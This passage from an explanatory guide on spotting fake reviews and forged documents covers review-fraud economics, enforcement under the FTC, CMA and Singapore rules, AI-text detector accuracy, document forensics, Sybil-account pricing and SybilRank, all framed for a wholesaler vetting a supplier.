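In a 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues estimated a loss of only $0.24 per purchase, about 1% of the median price, using a model of the Amazon market and data on the same kind of products, whose sellers recruited reviewers on Facebook. The two results are more compatible than they seem because the settings differ. In the experiment, every treated shopper saw a poor product with fake reviews among only five choices, and prices couldn't change. In the model, most products are honest, and their sellers lower prices in response to the cheats. A typical seller that buys reviews charges $0.23 more because of them, and a typical honest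 seller charges $0.06 less.

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) models two effects of fake reviews. The direct effect is misinformation, in which shoppers believe a false rating. The other is mistrust, in which shoppers know that fakes exist and doubt every rating, including those of honest sellers. The August 2025 version of the paper attributes most of the loss to misinformation. Mistrust also leads to bad purchases, but it makes sellers compete harder on price, which largely offsets the harm from those purchases.

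Honest sellers don't get that compensation. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, a summary of the 2025 work, reports that sellers who buy reviews sell 27.2% more units on average, while honest competitors sell 4.4% fewer. Mistrust harms these competitors more than the fakes do directly, because it forces them to cut prices to compete with worse products.

In a survey used for the model, 401 people looked at product pages and estimated the chance that each seller had bought reviews. Their average guess was surprisingly close to the truth, but they did poorly at identifying which sellers had done so. They were especially suspicious of very high ratings, which are a poor indicator of manipulation, and paid little attention to the number of reviews, which is one of the best signs of a credible rating. Reading the reviews didn't help them.

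A shopper misled by fake reviews still gets a humidifier, if a disappointing one, whereas the camera wholesaler could lose its whole £30,000.

### How many fakes platforms remove

Platforms announce large totals of removed reviews, but these totals don't show how many fakes stayed up. He and colleagues got closer to an answer by repeatedly copying the reviews of their 1,500 products and checking which disappeared. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers, compared with 23% on other products. The deleted reviews had higher ratings, longer text and more photographs than those that stayed, so Amazon seems to have been targeting the fakes.

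Amazon was slow to delete the reviews, however. The median deleted review stayed up for 53 days and the average for more than 100, while half of the campaigns ended within six days. Sellers had usually benefited before the reviews came down. Researchers did not see Amazon remove the products, ban the sellers or lower the products' position in search results. These figures are from 2020, before chatbots, and cover only reviews that reached the site, since nobody outside Amazon can count the reviews its filters block before they appear.

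The Singapore dealer's terms of sale give a rough hint of how often AI-written reviews get removed. He promised to replace reviews that platforms took down, up to 30% of the number purchased. He presumably expected to lose fewer than 30% on average, or set his prices to cover the loss.

Platforms have mixed incentives to do more against fake reviews. Believable fakes sell products, and Amazon earns a commission on each sale, but fakes also make shoppers trust all ratings less, which reduces sales. In a simulation from Gandhi and Hollenbeck's 2023 slides, these effects nearly cancelled out. Misinformation alone raised Amazon's revenue by 2.3% compared with a market without fakes, mistrust alone lowered it by 2.8%, and the two together lowered it by 0.2%.

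The gains and losses are nearly equal, which may explain why the conclusion changed between versions of the paper. In the 2024 draft, Amazon would lose slightly if all the fake reviews and the mistrust disappeared, but in the 2025 version, fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. Either way, a platform has little incentive to act, especially quietly. UCLA Anderson Review reports that finding and removing fakes without telling anyone costs a platform the most in the short run, because the platform gives up the extra sales and gains no trust in return. This is roughly what Amazon does. A platform would earn the most by persuading the public that it polices fakes thoroughly while removing just enough to be believed.

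This result comes from a model and doesn't show what Amazon's managers intend. According to Osborne, documents from Canada's Competition Bureau show that it is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. The bureau has made no finding against the company.

### What the law threatens

In the United States, an FTC rule in force since October 21, 2024 prohibits writing, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) goes through its sections. The rule covers AI-generated reviews and star ratings without text. Businesses may not pay for a review on condition that it is positive or negative, post reviews by managers or employees without disclosing the connection, or use groundless legal threats to suppress bad reviews. They also may not present a review site they control as independent,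 which matters in due diligence because a comparison site that ranks a supplier first may be controlled by that supplier. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.

The FTC was slow to enforce its consumer review rule. Its first visible step was to send warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. KJK's *FTC consumer review rule enforcement* (2026) reports that the letters covered conduct such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes the first two cases. In one of them, the FTC announced a proposed settlement in April 2026 with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller, over fake reviews by employees and rewards for five-star reviews.

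In the second case, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service in May, accusing it of advertising nonexistent local repair businesses across the country. They allege that it posted five-star reviews for these businesses, took the calls, and tried to find an independent technician to do each job.

The largest sum so far is the $100 million that the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay in November 2026. The FTC alleged that Shein misled customers about delivery times and the origin of its cotton as well as reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The money will compensate customers, and Shein admits no liability. The settlement was still a proposal on December 3 (Hooke, 2026, *Shopped at Shein?*). By then, nobody appears to have paid a civil penalty under the review rule.

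Britain banned fake reviews on April 6, 2025. A&O Shearman's *CMA targets fake online reviews in expanding consumer enforcement programme* lists undisclosed paid reviews, hidden negative reviews and misleading star ratings among the other banned practices. Cripps' *Fake reviews* (2026) explains that a business that publishes reviews can be liable even if it didn't know others had posted fakes.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the ban on fake reviews, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* reports that the CMA sent 54 advisory letters in July 2025 and opened its first formal cases in March 2026. These involve Autotrader, Feefo (which collects reviews for other businesses), the funeral company Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists. All five cases were still open on October 14, according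 to the CMA's own account, *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026). By then the CMA had settled seven other cases, all about pricing. Its first fine under the new powers, £4.2 million for the motoring organisation AA, was also for pricing, according to Travers Smith's *Consumer Law* (2026).

Singapore has caught more buyers of fake reviews, 45 businesses in all, but the consequences are milder. The businesses must remove the fakes, improve their internal controls and publish an apology for six months. The man who sold them the reviews must stop selling them and apologise too.

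These figures allow a very rough estimate of the expected penalty in the previous section's inequality. If each of the 18 reviews counted as a separate violation, the maximum US fine would be 18 × $53,088, or about $956,000. But the FTC wrote to ten companies, and if the crude estimate of 4.5 million products a year is anywhere near right, the chance of a letter was about one in 450,000 per product. Even if every letter had led to the maximum fine, the expected penalty would have been about $2. Enforcement has grown since then and 4.5 million is an upper limit, so the chance may be higher, but even if it were a hundred times higher, the expected penalty would be less than half of the $460 that the reviews cost.

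Many sellers are also abroad. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports research from George Mason University suggesting that fake praise can make customers lose trust in a business, but scammers who plan to disappear have no more reason to fear that than a fine. For now, only the platform's requirements make a fake review expensive, so a checker should look at those first.

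### Reading a counterparty's reviews

If the camera supplier has 300 reviews averaging 4.7 stars, the wholesaler should first find out what a person needs to post one. If a phone number is enough, a forger could have bought the accounts for all 300 for less than $80, plus whatever it takes to get past the filters, and the ratings deserve about as much weight as the claims on the supplier's own website.

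The number of reviews means more on platforms that require a purchase, because each fake review costs the seller money. But a verified-purchase mark doesn't show that an independent customer was satisfied, because reviewers recruited through Facebook had it too. Sherry He and colleagues found that the reviews Amazon deleted carried the mark about as often as the ones it kept.

A verified review also costs a sham seller less than it costs a genuine seller. In Gandhi and Hollenbeck's formula, most of the cost is the product that the reviewer keeps, but a sham seller whose customers are accomplices may send them nothing. It then pays only the tax and fees, about 17.5% of the price, which is $5.80 on a $33 item and less than a dollar on a $5 item. The wholesaler should therefore check what the reviewers bought, because two hundred verified reviews of phone cases and cables are poor evidence that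 a supplier can deliver a batch of cameras.

The next check is timing, and counting the reviews by month takes only a few minutes. Paid campaigns are short. On Amazon they lasted a median of six days and an average of 23, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Honest firms also get bursts of reviews after a product launch, a seasonal sale or an email asking for feedback, so the wholesaler can't conclude much from a burst alone.

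The ratings that follow a burst of reviews are more useful. If the burst came from satisfied customers, later customers should be about as pleased. If the seller paid for it, ratings tend to drop and one-star reviews to multiply within about two months. The wholesaler should therefore compare the average during the burst with the average in the months that followed, and give less weight to the overall average, which mixes the two. A steady rating for a year after the last burst is hard to produce with a paid campaign, unless the owner keeps paying. CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) records a similar case, in which Lambency Detailing, a Singapore car-care business, admitted posting fake five-star reviews for two years.

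Recent reviews also deserve less weight because half of the fakes that Amazon removed had been up for more than 53 days, so a fake posted last month may still be up. An investigator with time can save a copy of the page and look again two months later. If many five-star reviews have disappeared, the platform has probably removed some fakes. The wholesaler can't wait, because the offer expires this week, but it can ignore reviews from the last two months and see whether enough remain.

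Lambency's fake reviews carried the names of real customers, and they were discovered when one of those customers found a review she had never written. The text alone would probably not have revealed that they were fake. An investigator who independently contacts two or three of the named reviewers will learn more than one who reads all 300 reviews.

Negative reviews need the same scrutiny as positive ones. On a site that requires a purchase, a business that posts a fake one-star review of a rival must buy the product at full price, which gives the rival a sale, and any benefit is shared with the rival's other competitors. Gandhi and Hollenbeck therefore expect few fake negative reviews there. On a site that requires only a phone number, a fake review attacking a competitor costs the same few cents as one praising the reviewer's own business. The wholesaler should take a cluster of verified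 complaints about missing deliveries seriously, but be slower to reject a supplier over anonymous complaints that all arrived in the same week.

If the wholesaler concludes that the supplier bought its reviews, it still has to decide whether to go ahead with the deal. Suppose a tenth of genuine firms and half of shams buy reviews. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, and odds of 9 to 1 that the supplier is genuine fall to 1.8 to 1. The supplier is still more likely to be genuine than not, but the odds are far below the 10 to 1 that the camera deal needs. The wholesaler could raise them again by visiting the warehouse or placing a small trial order, but not by collecting more reviews.

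## Judging whether a text or document is fake by examining it

So far the wholesaler has judged the supplier's reviews by their number, dates and purchase marks. Most people just read a few reviews and decide whether they sound genuine. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when an AI model wrote half of the reviews.

In one study, researchers drew 25 genuine reviews at random from Amazon's home and kitchen category and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more in the style of ordinary customers. They recruited 300 adults in Britain, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and kept the 288 with complete data. Each participant read all 50 reviews alongside the product details, marked each as real or fake, and rated their confidence.

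The participants were right 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They accepted 65.8% of the genuine reviews and 64.2% of the fakes as real, so a reader's verdict that a review is real has a likelihood ratio of 65.8 / 64.2, or about 1.02, which is too close to 1 to be useful to the wholesaler. Participants who were confident or knew AI chatbots well were no more accurate than the others.

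Meng and colleagues then gave the same reviews to seven leading language models of early 2025, three times each. The models were right between 36% and 50% of the time. They identified about 9% of the fakes, compared with 36% for people. Grok-3 labelled every review real. The o1 model, which had written the fakes, identified a fake only once in 75 attempts.

People and models made different mistakes. The more stars a review had, the more likely people were to call it fake, so they did badly on genuine five-star reviews and missed fake complaints. Most of the models labelled nearly every review real, especially long, detailed ones.

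If readers tend to believe fake complaints, firms have a good reason to post them about rivals. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, found signs of this in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews. In the week after OpenAI released a model or cut its prices in 2023 and 2024, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones, and model releases accounted for most of the change. Trustpilot's filters may also remove fake praise more reliably than fake complaints, which would leave more of the complaints in the data.

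The experiment with British readers used only 50 reviews from one product category, and a single model wrote all the fakes, so a few unusually convincing ones could have shifted the result. Its findings about language models as judges are also out of date.

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI texts, with the AI texts mostly 150 to 300 words long. Models from 2023 and early 2024 averaged 52% accuracy because they called almost everything human. Models from 2026 averaged 93.7%. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise, from 55% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In that paper's larger test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

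The wholesaler can therefore paste the supplier's reviews into a current chatbot and get a much better judgment of whether they are fake than it would have got in 2025. It is hard to say how much better, because the texts in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751 words, while the genuine reviews in the British experiment averaged 36.

### How AI-text detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is by using a language model to estimate how likely each word was, given the words before it. AI models tend to pick likely words, while unlikely words appear more often and less evenly in human writing. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on this method.

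Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers. To build one, a developer collects many human texts, has AI models write counterparts, and trains a neural network to tell them apart. The network scores each new text, and the developer chooses a cut-off above which a text counts as AI. With a higher cut-off, the classifier wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts.

The good detectors are very accurate under favourable conditions. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free detector on 1,992 passages from before 2020 and on AI counterparts from four models. On Amazon reviews averaging 80 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human reviews and missed at most 0.5% of the AI ones. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 2% of the human reviews and missed up to 5% of the AI ones. The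 free detector wrongly flagged 31% and missed up to half.

On Amazon reviews under 50 words, Pangram's false alarm rate rose to 1.9%, and it missed no more than 1.5% of the AI reviews, while GPTZero missed up to 13%. These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose each cut-off to suit the same texts they then scored. The test also included only 160 human passages under 50 words, across all types of writing.

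A forger can make AI text harder to detect by giving the model real writing to imitate. Epoch AI tested the three commercial detectors, as they stood in June 2026, on passages of about 500 words. When a model wrote from a plain request, the detectors missed 3 of 891 attempts between them. When it first read five passages by a real author and copied the style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. The review dealer in Singapore was already working from his clients' genuine reviews, so the imitation figures are probably the better guide to professional fakes.

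New AI models cause a less predictable problem, because a classifier learns patterns in the output of the models it was trained on. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They trained detectors on rewrites by each company's earlier models and tested them on rewrites by its next one, with the cut-off set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new models, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, the first openly downloadable model in Meta's Muse family.

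In the same study, the version of Pangram on sale in September 2026 wrongly flagged one human abstract in 5,000, but it missed between 6.5% and 80% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 models caught nearly all the rewrites but flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A clean result from a cautious detector is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text, especially since a checker usually doesn't know which model a forger used.

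### Why short texts are harder

A detector that averages a score over all the words has less to go on in a short text, so its scores vary more. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to the false alarm rate. Take a cut-off that flags 1% of human passages 200 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of one, and 200 tokens is roughly 150 words.) If human passages score the same on average at every length, then at *n* tokens

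false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(*n* / 200))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. The rate is 5% at 100 tokens, 12% at 50 and 30% at 10.

Researchers tested how text length affects detectors that need no training on examples of AI text, using Wikipedia text, news and Amazon reviews. For Binoculars, the best of these detectors, a cut-off set to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens flagged 29% of them at 10 tokens. Setting a separate cut-off for each length corrected the false alarms, but Binoculars then caught only 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens, 22% at 50 and 11% at 10. The average genuine review in Meng and colleagues' sample would be about 50 tokens long.

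Trained classifiers do better than this on short text, as Pangram's results show, but a one-line review such as "Great service, fast delivery" contains almost no evidence for any detector to use. Janga and Zhan advise against basing a decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

### What a flag is worth

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector is wrong about many of the texts it flags. Suppose that 5% of a site's reviews are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine reviews. Out of 1,000 reviews, it flags 45 of the 50 fakes and 19 of the 950 genuine ones. It classifies 97.6% of all the reviews correctly, but 19 of the 64 it flags, or 30%, are genuine.

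The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A flag is 90% / 2% = 45 times more probable for a fake than for a genuine review, and the odds before the test were 1 to 19, so they become 45 to 19. Small changes in the assumptions have large effects:

| Share of reviews that are fake | Fakes caught | Genuine reviews flagged | Flagged reviews that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 90% |
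| 5% | 20% | 2% | 34% |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| 30% | 90% | 2% | 95% |

A starting share of 5% is plausible. Lerman and colleagues report that Trustpilot flags as fake about 6% of the unverified reviews it receives, though that counts only the fakes it recognises.

These error rates matter more to a platform deciding whether to delete a single review than to the wholesaler, which only needs to know whether the supplier's reviews as a whole are suspect. If all 300 of the supplier's reviews were genuine, a detector with a 2% false alarm rate would flag about 6 of them. If it flags 60, false alarms alone can't plausibly explain the result.

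There could still be an innocent explanation, because false alarms come in clusters. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports more false alarms on old web pages than the 1% its detector was set for. They were concentrated on particular sites, apparently because the detector reacted to the sites' templates. A review form that prompts customers with stock phrases might have the same effect. The wholesaler can test for this by running reviews of two or three competitors on the same site through the same detector. Checking 900 of these reviews would cost about $24 at the rate Desai and colleagues paid to use one of OpenAI's models, $27 per 1,000 documents.

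The wholesaler should also count only clear verdicts. Some detectors can label a text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting "mixed" labels as AI sharply raised the share of pre-ChatGPT essays that Pangram wrongly flagged.

### AI-written does not mean false

In the base-rate example, "written by AI" and "fake" were used as if they meant the same thing. They don't, and the difference weakens the method more than the detectors' errors do.

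Plenty of honest people write with AI. A satisfied customer with poor English may ask a chatbot to tidy up a review, and detectors often can't tell an edited review from one written entirely by AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human-written abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero 38%, though neither flagged any of the originals. Even a perfect detector of AI text would also have missed the false reviews written by people whom Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook in 2019 and 2020, because those reviewers wrote them by hand.

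Suppose a detector always identifies AI-written text correctly, and that AI wrote 60% of fake reviews and 20% of honest ones. In a set of 1,000 reviews with 50 fakes, the detector flags 30 fakes and 190 honest reviews, so only 14% of the flagged reviews are fake. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 45 to 3, and better software can't raise it. It will fall further as more honest customers use AI.

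The same applies to the supplier's own writing. An honest camera dealer abroad has good reason to have a chatbot write its website and emails. A trade reference that sounds AI-written is slightly more suspicious, since a customer supposedly wrote it, but busy customers use chatbots too.

Authorship matters more when a document's value depends on how it was produced. A photograph of a warehouse is evidence because a camera recorded a real place, so an AI-generated one is false whatever the supplier intended. A bank statement should come from the bank's system unchanged. For documents like these, signs of generation or editing bear directly on authenticity.

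### Inspecting statements, invoices and photographs

Forensic inspection of a document covers its content, its file data and its image. *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns* (Sexton, 2026) describes how this works at Ocrolus, a company that sells document checks to mortgage lenders. According to the company, its software first checks the arithmetic, such as whether the earnings on a payslip add up to the stated total. It then searches the metadata, the hidden record of how and when someone made the file, for traces of an AI tool or an editing program. Finally, it examines the pixels for alterations that a tired reviewer would overlook.

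Human experts look for much the same things. Morgan Lewis' *Strategies for Combatting the Proliferation of Fake Evidence* (2025), a law firm's guide for handling evidence in court, adds inconsistent fonts, oddities in the file's structure, and differences from other people's copies. It also advises asking for the file in its original format, because converting a document can obscure its metadata.

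Signs of editing in a document don't always mean fraud. Ocrolus's product manager gives the example of a borrower who blacks out an account number for privacy. An honest supplier may also open its bank statements in an editing program to combine three months into one file. Metadata that shows no editing is also weak evidence that a statement is genuine, since a photograph or scan of a printed statement carries none of the original file's history.

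AI has probably weakened pixel inspection more than any other method. Pixel inspection finds places where an altered part of an image differs from its surroundings, such as a pasted digit that is slightly sharper than its neighbours. If a model generates the whole page, there may be no altered part to find. An inspector then has to look for traces of the generator, and as with text, a new model may leave different traces. Some AI companies add watermarks so that generated images can be identified, and some issuers sign their files. A later section covers both.

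Peter Idziak, a mortgage attorney, told Sexton in 2026 that a chatbot can now change the look of a bank statement, which used to take a graphic designer. He has also seen borrowers generate fake loan estimates to convince a broker that another lender has offered them better terms. In Australia, Richard Atkinson, the regional head of fraud at the credit bureau Experian, said that spotting false payslips and bank statements by manual review was "nearing on impossible" (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect*). He linked the improvement in forgeries to the release of a Google image model in November 2025.

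Experian and Ocrolus both sell alternatives to manual review, so they benefit if people believe it has stopped working. Idziak has less to gain, but he too was giving an impression from his work, not a measurement. Their description of what the tools can do is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many loan files contain forgeries or how many of those a careful reviewer would catch.

Tchetchenian's article also reports that a partnership between Australia's financial crime agency and the banks analysed data from ten major banks and found suspected coordinated mortgage fraud, potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Patterns across many loans can reveal fraud even when every payslip looks genuine.

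### What inspection still catches

Inspection can still find contradictions, and arithmetic is the easiest place to start. On a bank statement, each balance should equal the one before it plus money in and minus money out. If a forger changes one deposit, every later balance will be wrong unless he changes those too. Software can check every line, and researchers have begun using language models to write such checks as code, as in *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025). The test catches careless forgers but won't catch someone who had a model rebuild the whole statement.

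Contradictions between documents take longer to find, but they expose more skilled forgers. Suppose the camera supplier sends an invoice for 100 cameras and a packing list that gives the weight as 40 kilograms. If a boxed camera weighs about one kilogram, at least one of those numbers is invented or mistaken. Copied wording is another clue, such as identical passages in audit reports on unrelated companies. A later section covers this.

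Contradictions with facts outside the file are the hardest for a forger to avoid. A model can keep twenty documents consistent with one another, but it can't make them agree with facts unavailable to both it and the forger. The wholesaler may know that the customer named in a reference stopped selling cameras last year, or that the port on the shipping document was closed that week. A checker who knows the trade is better placed to spot these contradictions than a general fraud analyst with better software.

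The supplier's behaviour can also suggest that a document is fake. Morgan Lewis suggests being wary of evidence that fits a claim too conveniently, a missing original, and an elaborate story about why the original is missing. These warning signs don't depend on the quality of the forgery. If the wholesaler asks for the statement as the bank's own PDF and gets a third screenshot and a long explanation, it has reason to be suspicious.

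A failed inspection is therefore much more informative than a clean one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of genuine suppliers send papers with a contradiction they can't explain, and that AI has cut the share among sham suppliers from 60% to 20%. A contradiction is then about 7 times more common among shams, down from 20 times. If the odds that a supplier is genuine start at 9 to 1, a contradiction still lowers them to about 1.4 to 1. Papers without a contradiction used to raise those odds to about 22 to 1, but now raise them only to 10.9 to 1, barely above the 10 to 1 required for the camera deal.

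The wholesaler should still spend half an hour checking the arithmetic, dates and weights, because finding a contradiction could save it £30,000. It should ask the supplier to explain any contradiction, since honest firms make typing errors too. If it finds none, it should ask the bank or the customer named on the document, which a later section covers, rather than keep examining the same pages.

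## Finding many accounts controlled by one party

The supplier's 300 reviews are much more useful to the camera wholesaler if 300 customers wrote them than if one person did. The wholesaler can't tell which happened by reading the reviews, but may be able to tell by examining the accounts that posted them. Accounts that look like separate people but belong to one party are called Sybil accounts. The name comes from *The Sybil Attack* (2002), in which Microsoft researcher John Douceur asked whether a system can ever be sure it doesn't contain any.

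### Why nobody can rule them out

Douceur wrote about networks of computers that store copies of one another's files, so that no single dishonest machine can destroy a file. This protection disappears if one machine poses as all the others. In his model, computers receive only messages from each other, just as the wholesaler sees only posts from the supplier's reviewers.

Such a computer has only three ways to find out whether two newcomers are separate. It can rely on a trusted agency, test the newcomers itself, or let members it has already accepted vouch for them. Douceur proved that testing and vouching both fail under realistic conditions.

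A test for duplicate accounts has to demand something one party can't do for two accounts at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so somebody with 1,000 times that member's computing power can pass as 1,000 members. The system also has to test everyone at the same time, because otherwise one machine can pass repeatedly under different names.

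Requiring members to vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If a system admits anyone whom three members vouch for, three dishonest members can admit as many fake identities as they like. If members don't coordinate their checks, even one dishonest person can get 300 identities into a system with 900 honest members by presenting a different identity to each group of three.

Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless everyone has nearly equal resources and all members check all identities simultaneously, conditions that no large system can meet.

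A system may depend on an outside organisation to stop one party from posing as many, even if that organisation never agreed to do so. One of Douceur's examples is a system that identifies each computer by its internet address, and so depends on the organisation that hands out addresses. Review sites that ask for a phone number likewise depend on phone companies to limit how many numbers one person can get. Where the companies set no such limit, the only remaining obstacle is the price of the numbers.

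### What an identity costs

Researchers at the University of Cambridge track that cost daily. Sellers offer to get fake accounts through the text-message check that most sites use at sign-up, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of their prices, covering more than 500 sites in every country. The journal Science published the analysis behind it, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues' *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). These are the average prices for the year to July 2025, with the cost of one account for each of the supplier's 300 reviews:

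| Country of the phone number | Price per verification | Price of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $1,479 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $972 |
| United States | $0.26 | $78 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $30 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $24 |

Account verifications are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo ID. A seller who wants thousands of numbers must buy thousands of cards and find identities to register them under. Elsewhere, cards are cheap, and one card can verify accounts on hundreds of sites. Sellers recover its price on the sites most in demand and sell the remaining verifications for a few cents each.

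The type of number matters too. Virtual numbers, which companies sell in bulk for business use, are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies them as virtual, and many sites have learned to block them. Numbers on physical SIM cards are much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of the attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another, and they put much of the difference down to the type of SIM. At the average American price, a 21% success rate would raise the cost of a working account from 26 cents to about $1.24, and a 90% rate would raise it to about 29 cents. (Unreliable providers may well charge less than the average, which would narrow the gap.)

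Prices also vary by site, with worldwide averages of 8 cents for Shopify, 12 cents for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. WhatsApp shows an account's phone number, which reveals its country, so a forger who wants to seem local has to buy local numbers. On Facebook, an account registered anywhere can pass as American.

Governments can raise these prices, though one country's rules may only send sellers elsewhere. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. Britain outlawed SIM farms, the banks of cards that sellers use, in April 2025. The published price averages end three months later, too soon to show much effect.

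All these prices are for accounts with no friends, purchases or past reviews. A site can make forgery more expensive by giving such accounts little weight, and most detection methods also check for this history.

### Ranking accounts by their links

A forger can connect a fake account to a thousand other fakes, but getting real people to connect with it is harder. Social networks can use this to find fake accounts. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known method, a four-step process called SybilRank.

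1. Staff pick some accounts, check by hand that they are genuine, and divide a fixed amount of "trust" equally among them.
2. In each round, a program splits every account's trust equally among the accounts it has links to.
3. The program stops after a small number of rounds, roughly the logarithm of the number of accounts. For 11 million accounts, that is about 23.
4. It divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks the accounts by the result. Staff then inspect the accounts at the bottom.

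In an example network of eight accounts, A, B, C and D are honest and all friends with one another. W, X, Y and Z are fakes, and their owner has linked them all to one another. The only link between the two groups is a friend request from W that D carelessly accepted. Staff have checked A, which starts with 432 units of trust, and the program runs for three rounds.

| Account | Links | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trust per link |
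|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 3 | 432 | 0 | 132 | 80 | 26.7 |
| B, honest | 3 | 0 | 144 | 84 | 96 | 32.0 |
| C, honest | 3 | 0 | 144 | 84 | 96 | 32.0 |
| D, honest, linked to W | 4 | 0 | 144 | 96 | 109 | 27.3 |
| W, fake, linked to D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 24 | 6.0 |
| X, Y and Z, fakes (each) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3.0 |

In the first round, A splits its trust equally among B, C and D. In the second, D passes a quarter of its 144 to W, the first fake to receive any trust. All trust reaching the fakes must cross the one link between D and W, so after three rounds the least trusted honest account still has more than four times as much trust per link as the most trusted fake.

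The program stops early because trust would otherwise spread until every account had 16.6 units per link, making the ranking useless. It divides each account's trust by its number of links because trust collects on well-connected accounts whether or not they are genuine. Without this division, a forger could move a fake account up the list by linking it to hundreds of others.

Cao and colleagues also proved a guarantee. If the honest part of the network is well connected and the fakes' links to it fall at random, the number of fakes that rank above honest accounts is at most proportional to

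links between fakes and honest accounts × log(number of accounts)

The number of fake accounts enters this formula only as part of the total, so adding ten thousand more behind the link from W to D would gain their owner almost nothing. This is useful now that software can open accounts by the thousand, but it depends on real links staying scarce.

Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, ran SybilRank on a snapshot of its 11 million accounts from August 2011. The researchers placed checked accounts in each of the 25 largest of the network's many separate communities, because honest users far from any checked account would have received too little trust. Staff inspected 100 random accounts from every 50,000, starting at the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all the accounts sampled from the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of those from the lowest 200,000. Above that, the share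 of fakes dropped quickly to about 50% and then to about 10%.

Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported to Tuenti were fake. Cao and colleagues calculated that staff would need about 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes with SybilRank and about 10,300 hours by checking user reports. They could not publish an estimate of how many fakes SybilRank missed because Tuenti kept that figure confidential.

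### When fakes make real friends

SybilRank's weak point turned out to be its assumption that fake accounts have few links to real ones. Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015), in *Íntegro*, ran it at Tuenti again on a snapshot from February 2014, and only 43% of the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake.

Part of the difference comes from how the two teams prepared the data. The 2012 test covered the whole network, including many dormant accounts, and removed links from accounts with extremely many friends, some of which were fakes that had got deep into the network. The 2014 test covered only active users. Some higher-ranked fakes had 300 to 539 friends, compared with an average of 254 for all users. Boshmaf and colleagues also cite a market where forgers could buy connections to 1,000 users for $26 or less.

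In the network of eight, three more carelessly accepted links are enough to make the ranking worthless. Suppose that each fake wins one real friend, with W linking to D, X to A, Y to B and Z to C. After three rounds, the real accounts B, C and D have 16.9 units of trust per link, and so does the fake X. A, the account that staff checked by hand, has 10.1, the same as the fakes W, Y and Z.

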